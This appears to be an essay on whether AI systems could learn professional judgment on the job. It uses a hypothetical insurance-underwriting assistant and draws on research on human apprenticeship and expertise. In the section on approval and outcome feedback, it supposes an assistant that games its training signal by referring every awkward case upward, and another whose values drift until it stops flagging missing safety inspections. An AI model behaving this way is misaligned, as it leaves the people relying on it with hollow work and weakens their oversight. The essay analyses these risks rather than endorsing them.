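# Whether AI Systems Could Acquire Professional Judgment Through Supervised Participation in Practice

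## Professional judgment and learning after deployment

Professional judgment is the ability to decide well in a particular case where rules run out, conflict or should be set aside. People in medicine, law, insurance and the trades acquire much of it through supervised participation, which means doing real work with limited responsibility under someone who corrects the work and answers for it. An AI system that learned judgment the same way would have to keep learning after deployment, when its developer has released it and people are using it. Most language models now used in offices (programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can read documents, write text and operate other software) do not do this by default. Their developers train them before release, and a correction that a customer makes afterwards may have no effect on the model's later work.

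### Judgment, facts and rules

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board sets binding standards of practice for actuaries, who estimate what an insurer's policies will eventually cost. Coggins, then the board's chairperson, explained in 2016 how those standards treat judgment. Under the introductory standard, an actuary needs specialised training and the broader understanding that comes with experience to exercise judgment, though the standard does not define the term. The word "must" in the standards means that the board foresees no reasonable alternative. Even so, an actuary who concludes that the prescribed practice would be wrong for a given assignment may depart from it and still comply by disclosing the departure, the reason for it and its effect.

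Under the introductory standard, two actuaries can also reasonably reach different conclusions from the same facts. Since the same rules bind both, judgment must involve more than knowing the facts and following the rules. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism Counts* (2023) describes it as applying training, knowledge and experience together, within the standards, to reach an informed decision. Much of judgment is noticing that a case differs from the cases a rule was written for. Some of that noticing is tacit knowledge, which shows in what people do but which they cannot fully put into words. The duty to disclose limits how much can stay tacit, because an actuary who departs from a standard must give a reason, even if it conveys less than the actuary noticed.

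### An assistant in an underwriting office

Underwriters decide which risks an insurer will take on, at what price and on what conditions. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, they enter an applicant's details into software and then evaluate its recommendation. They typically rely on that recommendation for common types of insurance, such as car insurance, but do more of their own analysis for lines such as workers' compensation.

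Suppose an insurer has an AI assistant work with a senior underwriter on commercial property and liability insurance, one of the harder lines. For each application, the assistant reads the forms, inspection reports and financial statements, checks them against the insurer's written guidelines, and recommends accepting, declining or referring the case. The senior underwriter edits the recommendation and makes the decision. Any claims arrive months or years later.

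Systems of nearly this design exist. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model. The model drafts a recommendation to bind (issue the policy), decline or refer, critiques the draft under separate instructions, and revises it once. A human underwriter then accepts, modifies or overrides the result. On 500 test cases, the recommendations matched the reference decision 96% of the time, against 92% without the critique. Experienced underwriters had set the reference decisions by consensus, so the 96% measures agreement with underwriters. The study did not test whether the policies would have lost money. Large insurers are moving in the same direction. *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026) reported that AIG was testing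 teams of agents under human oversight, which its chief executive, Peter Zaffino, called essential. In such a team, for example, one agent extracts data, another compares the risk with the guidelines, and another benchmarks the price.

A written guideline can give the wrong answer even when the assistant applies it perfectly. *It's Called Underwriting! Maybe You Heard of It*, which Boggs wrote for insurance agents, gives an example. An insurer's guideline may require a protective safeguards endorsement for every business that stores more than a set amount of flammable liquid. This clause makes fire cover depend on the policyholder keeping a named safety device, here the sprinkler system, in working order. But the insurer may be willing to drop the clause if the business keeps the liquid in an approved cabinet or outside the building.

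If a furniture workshop keeps its varnish in such a cabinet, the assistant still follows the guideline and recommends the clause. The senior underwriter strikes the clause out, knowing that the cabinet largely removes the hazard behind the guideline. A junior colleague who saw the same thing would have to refer the case upward because they lack the authority to waive the guideline. Boggs separates optional guidelines, which are negotiable, from basic ones, which no underwriter may alter. An insurer's basic guidelines might, for example, rule out any timber-framed restaurant that has no sprinklers and poor public fire protection, whatever its other merits. Part of the senior underwriter's skill is telling the two kinds apart.

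The insurer could write the cabinet into the guideline, and the assistant would then get this case right by following rules. But each written exception has its own terms to interpret, such as what counts as an approved cabinet or as outside the building, so longer manuals seem to move the need for judgment more than they remove it. Utica First's *Commercial Lines Underwriting Guide & Procedure Manual* requires an apartment building's roof to be 20 years old or newer and bars restaurants from storing or recharging e-bikes in the building. Other entries are less definite. A repair garage must have "above average" housekeeping. An apartment building's past claims must come to less than 30% of its premiums, although the insurer may discount losses "under certain circumstances", which the entry does not list.

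General knowledge of insurance does not fill the gap either. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as assistants to a simulated underwriter at a fictional company with its own guidelines. When asked to recommend products, two of the smaller models named products absent from those guidelines 58% to 66% of the time, because they relied on what they had learned in training about the products insurers commonly sell.

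### Where a system can keep what it learns

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use. A frozen model could still learn, because the weights are only one of three places that can store experience.

The most immediate is the current context, the text that the model is reading. If the senior underwriter says that an approved cabinet removes the need for the clause, the assistant can apply that remark to the next application in the same session. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to examples and corrections in the current text without any change to its weights. The adaptation is lost when the session ends and the software clears the text. Roy and Singh reset their system after every case, so the assistant was the same for the five-hundredth application as for the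 first.

External memory lasts longer. It consists of notes, past cases and saved procedures that the system stores outside the weights and feeds back to the model later. The software around the assistant could save the remark about cabinets as a note, then retrieve it by search and add it to the context when another application mentions flammable liquids. The correction works only if the search finds the note and the model uses it properly, but anyone can read the note, and anyone with access can delete it.

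To change a model's weights, engineers collect corrections and train the model further on them, making the preferred recommendation more likely. The model can then use the lesson without retrieving it, and may apply it to cases that nobody would have thought to label as being about cabinets. But the lesson is spread across many weights, so a supervisor cannot look it up or delete it.

Deployment-time learning is any lasting change in a system's behaviour that comes from its experience in use, whether the system stores the change in its weights or outside them. In-context learning alone does not count because it ends with the session, but it contributes when the system saves something from the session for later.

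*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of whether AI agents improve over a series of work assignments, puts both kinds of lasting change into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here n counts updates, not cases. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the weights, and s for the state, meaning whatever the system retains outside the weights, such as notes and saved procedures. The experience available for learning is e: records of what the assistant did, the senior underwriter's edits, and any later results. One e may bundle many cases. U is the update procedure, which takes the present weights, the present state and the experience, and returns the weights and state that the system will use next. With a frozen model the procedure returns the weights as it found them:

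Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

In the workshop case, e is the application together with the deleted clause, s gains a line about cabinets, and U is whatever process chose to write that line and settled its wording. A procedure that recorded "the senior underwriter dislikes this clause" would satisfy the formula just as well as one that recorded the reason, because the formula does not require a change to be an improvement. *Continual Learning Exam* therefore adds the aim that updates should improve later work while preserving useful earlier abilities. Preserving those abilities has long been difficult when updates change the weights. Research in 1989 found that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting.

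### How far an update reaches, and how soon

A note in one insurer's files changes how one copy of the assistant behaves in that workplace. If the developer instead gathers corrections from many customers, retrains the model and distributes the new weights, every copy changes. Human apprentices learn only locally; what one trainee picks up does not automatically pass to all the others. Shared updates let a system draw on far more cases than any person could see in a career, but they also spread one insurer's practices to others where they may not apply. Waiving the clause for cabinets is right at an insurer that treats the guideline as optional, but it is a breach of authority at one that treats the same guideline as basic.

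How quickly a system learns from a correction is separate from how widely that correction applies. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a design that learns at two speeds. The system immediately stores each correction by a supervising professional in a memory that belongs to one client organisation, and within hours it retrieves the correction to guide later outputs. The model itself stays the same, so the organisation can reverse the change. Once enough corrections have accumulated, the organisation can use them to retrain the model, and a quality check rejects a bad update before it takes effect. Weber and Taneja do not specify how many corrections are enough, leaving that to future work. Either step could affect one organisation or many, since an organisation can retrain a copy that only it uses, and a vendor could add a new note to every customer's memory within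 the hour.

### Approval feedback and outcome feedback

Approval feedback shows whether a person accepted, edited or liked the output. The underwriting assistant receives some on every application, often the same day. The system that Weber and Taneja describe depends on this feedback. It gives full weight to a professional's acceptance or correction, and in their pilot it gave 0.35 times as much weight to an automatic ranking by a second model.

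An edit is hard to interpret. Whoever deleted the clause may have been following a rule about cabinets, but they may also have been doing a valued broker a favour, acting on a good opinion of this particular owner, or working in haste. Weber and Taneja concede that any finite record of what an expert did is consistent with many different accounts of how the expert thinks.

Outcome feedback shows how a decision turned out, and it is often late or missing. For an underwriter, it comes from claims. AIG reports how quickly it pays claims on average in its annual report for 2025. In the table, year 1 is the year the loss occurred, and the later columns add up the company's yearly averages.

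| AIG's US business | Share of losses paid in year 1 | By end of year 3 | By end of year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and special risks | 36.4% | 76.9% | 88.7% |
| Workers' compensation | 11.0% | 38.5% | 51.0% |
| Other casualty (mainly liability cover) | 5.3% | 26.8% | 52.6% |
| Excess casualty (liability above another policy's limit) | 1.1% | 20.0% | 50.6% |

An insurer hears of many claims before it pays them and estimates their cost in the meantime, so some information comes earlier than these figures suggest. But the estimates can change a lot. At the end of 2016, AIG estimated its excess casualty losses for that year at $898 million. By the end of 2025, the estimate had risen to $1,305 million. An assistant that learned from the first estimate would have learned that those risks turned out better than they did.

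An insurer cannot find out from its own records whether declining an application was a mistake, because a declined application produces no claims for it. When the insurer does provide cover, a single outcome proves little. Chance affects whether the workshop burns down, so only a large number of similar cases would show whether waiving the clause was wise. Insurers may be tempted to rely instead on measures that are available sooner. Musselwhite reported that Zaffino credited AIG's existing assistant with 30% more quoted applications in one line of property business and 55% less time to quote, but neither figure measures losses.

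Learning from either kind of feedback can go wrong. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers meant the signal to measure. An assistant trained to have its recommendations pass unedited could learn to refer every awkward case upward, because a referral leaves little to edit. Feedback contamination occurs when a system's own earlier outputs, its users' wish to be pleased, or attackers corrupt its later training signal. If the senior underwriter grows used to the assistant's drafts and stops checking them, each acceptance reinforces the assistant's existing habits. Over a longer period, continued learning may also cause value drift, an unintended change in what a system aims at or refuses to do. An assistant that once flagged every missing safety inspection might stop doing so after a thousand corrections from hurried staff.

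How much such errors cost depends on how much the assistant is allowed to do alone. Entrustment is a supervisor's decision to let a learner do a given task with less supervision. Insurers already give people different levels of authority. Utica First, for example, lets its agents commit the company to as much as $1.5 million of property cover on an eligible repair garage, and requires prior approval above that. An insurer could similarly let the assistant renew policies for small shops with only occasional checks.

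### Four positions and four disputed questions

One position is that AI must learn on the job, because the experience that forms judgment arises in particular workplaces and no training set assembled beforehand can contain it. Others hold that developers can train judgment in before deployment with enough cases, simulated practice and expert correction. On this view, a frozen model with the right documents in its context would be enough. A more radical view is that machines cannot take part in a practice at all, because they lack the kind of understanding, stake or responsibility it requires. A fourth position is that organisations should let a deployed system change only in steps that someone has tested and approved, whatever it could learn by itself.

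These positions differ on four questions. Do current AI systems learn from experience at work or only store it? Does feedback at work teach judgment, or only what supervisors tend to approve? Do a system's values remain stable while it keeps learning? Can supervisors keep up with a changing system well enough to tell when it has earned more responsibility?

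## How people learn judgment by working under supervision

The idea of an AI apprentice is based on human apprenticeship, which does not always work. After several years of supervised work, some people can handle cases that no manual covers, while others in the same trade can do little more than their first task. Anthropologists, psychologists and medical educators have tried to explain the difference, mostly by watching people learn and sometimes by measuring how well they later performed.

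### Tailors and butchers

Much modern thinking about apprenticeship goes back to *Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger, 1991). Lave and Wenger compared studies of midwives in Yucatán, tailors in Liberia, US Navy navigators, supermarket butchers and members of Alcoholics Anonymous, and argued that people learn a practice by taking part in it. They called this legitimate peripheral participation. It is legitimate because the community accepts the newcomer as someone doing its real work, and peripheral because the newcomer at first does only a small part of that work.

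Lave watched the tailors between 1973 and 1978. Each shop had several masters, and apprentices could watch them work. Apprentices stayed for five years on average, starting with hats and children's drawers and ending with a formal suit. They learned the steps of making each garment in reverse, first sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then sewing the pieces together, and finally cutting the cloth. The finishing work taught them how the whole garment fitted together, and sewing taught them why the pieces were shaped as they were. This order also kept serious failures rare, because a tailor can unpick a crooked hem but can't easily rescue badly cut cloth.

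The butchers' apprentices also did real work, but they learned much less. According to the 1972 study that Lave and Wenger used, new apprentices usually started on the meat-wrapping machine. An apprentice who ran it competently stayed there until another arrived, which could take years. In some supermarkets, apprentices working at the machine could not see the qualified butchers cutting meat. One apprentice admitted being scared to enter the cutting room because everyone there knew so much more. Managers had a commercial reason for this arrangement, because a skilled butcher who stopped to teach was not cutting meat. Trade school did little to help. It taught apprentices to sharpen knives, although by then a company delivered sharpened knives to the shops.

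Being present in a workplace is therefore not enough to learn judgment. A junior underwriter who only types application details into the insurer's software is in much the same position as the apprentice at the wrapping machine. An AI assistant that received the documents and the final decision, but not the senior underwriter's conversation with the broker in between, would also see only part of the work.

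Moving through a whole process also benefits the team, as the navigators show. Fixing a ship's position near a harbour took six people, and novices worked through the six jobs in the order the information travelled, from the depth sounder and sighting telescopes to the chart. The people who plotted the position had once taken the measurements themselves, which made the team better at detecting and diagnosing errors.

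These cases are persuasive but limited evidence. The ethnographers described a few workplaces closely, without comparison groups or tests of how skilled the learners became. The tailors and butchers also differed in many ways besides access to skilled work, including pay, product and country. infed's *Jean Lave, Etienne Wenger and communities of practice* (2013), an overview for educators, adds that Lave and Wenger tended to romanticise such communities. Some communities keep newcomers out, and Lave and Wenger underrate the uses of formal teaching.

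### Making an expert's thinking visible

A junior underwriter cannot watch a senior one weigh a risk the way a tailor's apprentice can watch a master sew. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1986), Collins, Brown and Newman tried to adapt the tailoring apprenticeship Lave described to work done mainly in the head. Their report became a book chapter in 1989, and Collins, Brown and Ann Holum restated its six teaching methods in a 1991 article for teachers, *Cognitive Apprenticeship: Making Thinking Visible*.

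The core of the approach is modelling, coaching and scaffolding. In modelling, the expert performs the task while the learner watches, which in mental work means thinking aloud. With the furniture workshop's application open, the senior underwriter might remark that the varnish is the main hazard, check how the business stores it, find the approved cabinet, and explain why the sprinkler clause now adds little. In coaching, the junior takes the next application, from a joinery, while the senior watches and asks what happens to the sawdust. Scaffolding is support that lets the learner finish a task that would otherwise be too hard. The senior could supply a list of hazards to look for, or handle the liability cover and leave the junior only the property cover. As the junior improves, the senior gradually withdraws this help, which is called fading.

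Articulation and reflection make learners more aware of their own reasoning. In articulation, the learner has to explain that reasoning. For example, the junior explains why the clause is unnecessary for the workshop but essential for a restaurant. In reflection, the learner compares their reasoning with someone else's. Junior and senior might assess the same application separately, then compare their decisions and what each noticed first. In exploration, the last method, the learner has to find problems as well as solve them. The senior could ask the junior to review a year of bakery applications and identify what the guidelines don't cover.

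The order of tasks also matters. The 1991 article recommends that learners grasp the whole task before practising its parts, and that tasks become more complex and then more varied. Variety bears most directly on judgment, because it teaches learners when a technique does not apply. Workplaces do not order tasks this way, because the job's demands determine what the learner practises. Collins and colleagues called this one of the great inefficiencies of traditional apprenticeship. A junior underwriter, for example, could spend a year on small shops without seeing a foundry.

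Some parts of cognitive apprenticeship have experimental support, but it comes from schools. In reciprocal teaching, a method of teaching reading, a teacher and pupils take turns questioning, summarising and clarifying a text, and the teacher gradually withdraws. The 1991 article reports that poor readers in a pilot study rose from 15% to 85% on comprehension tests after about twenty sessions. Six months later they scored 60%, and they returned to 85% after one more session. Classroom groups rose from about 40% to 80%. These gains are large, but the teacher knows the correct answers to a comprehension test in advance, and a hard underwriting case often has no answer known in advance.

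### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Experts who think aloud can pass on only what they can put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His best-known example is the cyclist who keeps balance without knowing how, or with a wrong idea of how.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We attend to a whole, such as a face, while relying on details we do not attend to, such as the set of the eyes. Our knowledge of the details is tacit to the extent that we cannot say what they are. Attending to them can spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Polanyi thought that medical diagnosis worked the same way. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but a student can learn to recognise the disease in a patient only by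 practising under a teacher.

The teacher's role follows from a limit on what a teacher can put into words. Explaining a term eventually requires pointing to examples, and the learner has to work out what the examples have in common. A learner who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* that Gulick quotes in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Polanyi concludes that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master absorbs the rules of the craft without noticing, including rules the master could not state.

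People can sometimes make their tacit knowledge explicit. Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some of the actions that make up a skill, although a learner still has to discover how to coordinate them. He also cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after some of them. People came to anticipate the shocks but misidentified the syllables that preceded them. In similar experiments, some participants worked out what brought on the shock and then deliberately avoided it. A junior underwriter might likewise feel uneasy about a kind of application for months before finding out why.

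An apprentice who learns by imitation can absorb a master's prejudices in the same way as the master's skill. If neither of them can state the rule the apprentice has learned, they can't easily check it.

### From rules to intuition

Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, a mathematician and a philosopher, described how a learner's use of rules changes with experience. They first set out their model in a report for the US Air Force, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980). Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates it with driving:

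| Stage | The driver | A comparable underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a set speed | Applies the limit on flammable liquids as written |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to whether the engine is racing or straining | Also recognises a badly run workshop from photographs |
| Competent | Chooses what to attend to, such as speed on a curve, and works out what to do | Decides to treat the case as mainly a fire risk, and reads the documents accordingly |
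| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is too fast, then decides how to slow it | Sees at once that the clause serves no purpose, then considers how to change the policy |
| Expert | Slows the car without deliberating | Strikes out the clause and moves on |

At the competent stage, the learner can recognise more features than anyone could consider at once, and no teacher can list every type of situation, so the learner has to choose a perspective without knowing whether it is right. Dreyfus argued that people progress beyond this stage only if they feel responsible for that choice, taking satisfaction in the successes and regretting the mistakes. He cited Patricia Benner's research on nurses, in which trainees who stayed detached stopped improving.

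His evidence for expert intuition was more limited. The chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. But the test involved only one player, and chess has fixed rules.

The main criticism is that experts do more deliberate reasoning than the model allows. Gobet (2018), a psychologist who studies expertise, cited research going back to the 1940s in which strong chess players searched through possible moves when they needed to. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) replied that this was a caricature, because the Dreyfus brothers' book *Mind Over Machine* discusses how experts deliberate. Gobet objected that the book says both that experts calculate when things are not going normally and that they do not, without explaining when each applies. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy,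 Lahaye and colleagues (2023) briefly showed positions to 63 players, and the stronger players evaluated them better. This result supports the idea that experts understand positions rapidly, but Gobet's theory also predicts it.

The dispute matters here because professional judgment concerns cases that rules don't settle, and many of those are unusual. Dreyfus accepted that an expert facing an unfamiliar situation may have to calculate. The model is therefore less clear and less convincing about the cases that most need judgment than about familiar work. Peña (2010) similarly found it debatable whether the model explains how doctors acquire clinical skills, which combine implicit and explicit knowledge.

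### Deciding how closely to supervise

None of these accounts tells a supervisor when to let a trainee work alone. The Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate addressed that problem in 2005 by dividing a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities. Each is a unit of real work, such as admitting a patient or managing a routine birth, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown enough competence. Supervisors then choose among five levels of supervision for each activity:

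| Level | What the trainee may do | In an underwriting office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe only | Sit in while the senior renews policies for small shops |
| 2 | Act with the supervisor present | Prepare a renewal with the senior alongside |
| 3 | Act with the supervisor quickly available | Handle a renewal alone, but call the senior if anything looks odd |
| 4 | Act without supervision | Renew policies up to a set value, subject to occasional audit |
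| 5 | Supervise others | Train the next junior to handle renewals |

Levels are set for each activity, so the same junior could be at level 4 for small shops and level 1 for chemical plants. Granting more independence means accepting the risk of cases that neither the supervisor nor the trainee has seen, whereas an examiner judges only work the trainee has already done. Ten Cate and Chen argued in 2020 that supervisors should therefore consider a trainee's integrity, reliability, initiative and humility as well as capability. By humility they meant knowing one's limits and being willing to ask for help. Level 3 depends on humility, because the supervisor hears about a difficult case only if the trainee recognises that it is difficult.

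Custom still largely determines how quickly trainees move to the next stage. A 2025 review, *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, found that educators cited the Dreyfus model more than any other theory, but that it gives no concrete guidance on adjusting supervision from stage to stage. The review found the same problem with Miller's pyramid, a model of clinical assessment that underpins many schemes of entrustable activities. The pyramid's levels run from knowing a fact to performing the work unaided, and later authors added a level for being trusted to do the work.

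### When practice produces judgment

Long experience can also leave people confident and wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to establish when experience can teach sound intuition. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that learning sound intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and enough opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

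An uncertain environment can still meet the first condition. Kahneman and Klein gave the example of poker, which is regular enough for good players to learn which choices improve their odds. Property underwriting is probably similar, since sprinklers and safe storage reduce losses on average. The second condition is harder for an underwriter to meet, especially in liability insurance, where claims are slow. A professional can therefore have sound intuitions about one part of the job and poor ones about another, which Kahneman and Klein called fractionated expertise.

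Quick feedback can still mislead. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback accurately reflects the quality of a judgment, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or distorted. He illustrated the wicked kind with the physician Lewis Thomas's story of a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for identifying patients about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands, and many of them fell ill a week or two later. He saw many cases with clear results, but he was infecting the patients himself, so each correct prediction made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

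Underwriters' decisions can also distort the experience they learn from. Suppose an underwriter distrusts restaurants under new ownership and charges them too much. Careful owners can find cheaper cover elsewhere, so those who stay are disproportionately the ones other insurers would not take. They have more fires, and the underwriter concludes that the distrust was justified. More cases would strengthen this mistake, because the underwriter's prices determine which restaurants appear in the record.

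Research on doctors shows that experience alone may do little to improve performance. In 2005, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how practising doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Thirteen evaluations found no association, and two found that performance rose with experience and then fell. More experienced doctors did better in only two evaluations, and in one of those only on some measures.

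Most of the evaluations in the review tested knowledge or compliance with current standards of care, and only a few measured what happened to patients. Tests of knowledge and compliance don't capture skill in deciding when a standard should not apply. Doctors who trained thirty years ago also learned different standards, so comparing older and younger doctors at one moment cannot show that any individual got worse. Even so, the review makes it hard to maintain that years of practice alone improve professional work.

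The quality of a doctor's training, by contrast, seems to have lasting effects. In 2009, Asch and colleagues published a study of about 4.9 million births in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who delivered the babies had trained in 107 residency programmes, where doctors in the United States do years of supervised hospital work after medical school. The researchers ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients suffered major complications, adjusting for differences between patients. The rate was 13.6% for graduates of the worst fifth of programmes, about a third higher than the 10.3% for graduates of the best fifth.

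Asch and colleagues adjusted for scores in the medical licensing exams to check whether better programmes simply attract better doctors, and the ranking hardly changed. However, exam scores cannot capture every difference between trainees, and the trainees were not randomly assigned to programmes. The study also cannot identify what the better programmes did differently. But it does measure patient outcomes on a very large scale, which few studies of apprenticeship have done.

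### When the expert no longer needs help

Programmes can differ in how much of the work trainees do. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes two years of watching surgeons and trainees at 18 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon and the trainee both have their hands in the patient, and the trainee takes over the harder parts as the senior steps back. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon do the whole operation from a console. Beane describes a typical trainee who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure, because the senior surgeon knows the trainee would be slower and make more mistakes.

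The surgeons no longer needed a trainee's help to operate, and teaching now took extra time and added risk, much as it did for the supermarket managers. Teaching therefore declined without the surgeons deciding to stop it. Hospitals also expected trainees to master both open and robotic surgery in too little time, and many mastered neither.

A minority of trainees did become expert, often by bending the rules in what Beane calls shadow learning. Some trainees in urology, the specialty with the most robotic experience, rotated into departments whose senior surgeons knew the robot less well. Those surgeons were more willing to let the trainees operate but less able to notice their mistakes.

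Beane found a similar pattern in other researchers' fieldwork. At an investment bank, junior analysts had started collecting financial data from software and passing it to senior partners, who did the valuations. One group ignored this arrangement and worked through the valuations together. This was slower and introduced errors that were hard to catch. But the juniors learned the whole process, and the group discovered that different software packages sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

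Beane's evidence comes from observation and interviews. He did not compare patients' results under different kinds of training, and trainees willing to break rules may differ from the others in ambition or ability. Still, the mechanism he identifies could operate wherever a machine lets an expert work without a junior's help. A profession that trains fewer juniors will eventually have fewer people who can supervise other people or machines.

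### What a learner needs

Taken together, this research supports five conditions for learning judgment at work, though the evidence for them is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for valid and timely feedback. Kahneman and Klein based their conditions on laboratory research and field studies of experts, and the weak results for experience in medicine are what one would expect where feedback is poor. In a 1996 review, Kluger and DeNisi combined 607 measurements of feedback's effects. Feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. It tended to help less when it drew people's attention to themselves and away from the task.

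The evidence that access to real cases matters comes mainly from ethnography. In settings as different as supermarkets and operating theatres, people who could not reach the difficult work did not learn it. The obstetric study is consistent with this explanation but does not test it. Beane recommends that learners struggle near the limit of their ability in real work rather than in simulations, but he did not compare the two.

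Graded responsibility has similar backing, as well as a long history of use in the professions. The tailors' sequence and ten Cate's levels are both sensible ways to let people practise while limiting the damage they can do. The research does not establish how fast responsibility should grow, or how a supervisor should recognise that someone is ready.

School experiments with reciprocal teaching, which made pupils state and criticise their own reasoning, support explanation as a way to learn. Evidence from everyday work is more indirect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, analysed 128,569 conversations between people and AI chatbots about coding and writing. Users tested, revised or extended ideas in only 4.9% of their messages, but did so more often in conversations where the chatbot gave feedback or explained its reasons. However,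 the researchers did not measure whether anyone learned, and people who are already thinking hard may ask for more explanation.

As Polanyi pointed out, an expert's explanation may also leave out much of what the expert noticed. An underwriting trainee therefore needs both the reason for deleting a clause and enough similar cases to learn what that reason leaves out.

Answering for results is the least settled condition. Dreyfus considered it essential to becoming an expert, and some philosophers go further, arguing that a machine cannot take part in a practice because nothing is at stake for it. The evidence Dreyfus cited came from interviews and observations of nurses, which cannot easily separate the effect of feeling responsible from the effect of already caring about the work. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that people think more carefully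 when they expect to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. When they know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it.

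## The case that AI must learn on the job

An apprentice gets real cases, feedback and explanation in one workplace, from people who already do the work. Some researchers and writers think an AI system will have to learn in the workplace too, because much of what it needs to know exists nowhere else. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, came to this view after trying to use language models as staff. David Silver, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed reached it through their work on reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward.

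### Teaching the saxophone by written instructions

Patel (2025) set out his argument in a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. These tasks are short, self-contained and text-based, so they should have suited the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. He kept hiring people because they improved. His editors had noticed many small things about what he and his audience liked, without anyone having to design a training exercise for each one. With a model, he could only keep rewriting the instructions.

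Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker piece without any practice. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third. He argued that no notes would ever be good enough, because a player learns by blowing, listening and adjusting.

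Patel accepted that models learn within a session. When he replaced a model's bad paragraphs with his own and showed it the difference, its suggestions for an essay became good after about four paragraphs. But the model lost this improvement when the session ended, and saving a summary did not reliably preserve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can compress a long session into a summary and continue from it. Patel found that it would then often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it. An underwriting assistant would make the same mistake if its note recorded the missing sprinkler clause but not the cabinet.

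In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel cited AI companies' own spending as evidence that models were not close to learning as people do. The companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models were close to learning as people do, he argued, this effort would make little sense, because they could pick up such skills at work. Jobs also require judgment and context that differ from person to person and from day to day, so no fixed set of skills would cover them.

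Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the gap between people and AI systems is one of degree. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He thought current systems do this worse because they judge their own work poorly and learn little from each example, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought that some ordinary further training would solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made it easy to use. If Greenblatt is right, Patel's problems had more to do with the lack of a product than with what the models could learn. Either way, Patel was describing one person's experience with the models of early 2025, and he did not measure how fast his editors or his tools improved.

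### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that language models learn from what people have already written and what people approve of, and that both sources run out. Most of the text that could improve a strong model has been used or soon will be, and it can't contain discoveries no one has made yet. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

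Silver and Sutton propose two changes that bear on judgment. The first is that a system should learn from one long stream of experience, as people do, instead of starting again with each request. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change advice that did not work. The second is that rewards should be "grounded", meaning that they measure the consequences of what the system does. At present an expert typically rates a model's output before anyone knows what it will lead to. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that it limits performance, because the model cannot discover a better strategy that the expert underrates.

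People can still supply a grounded reward. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe is predicting one. For an underwriting assistant, approval feedback is a form of prejudgement, and outcome feedback is a grounded reward. An assistant that learned only from the senior underwriter's edits could never find out that she overcharges restaurants under new ownership. It might find this out from claims, but only if the insurer sometimes charged such restaurants less.

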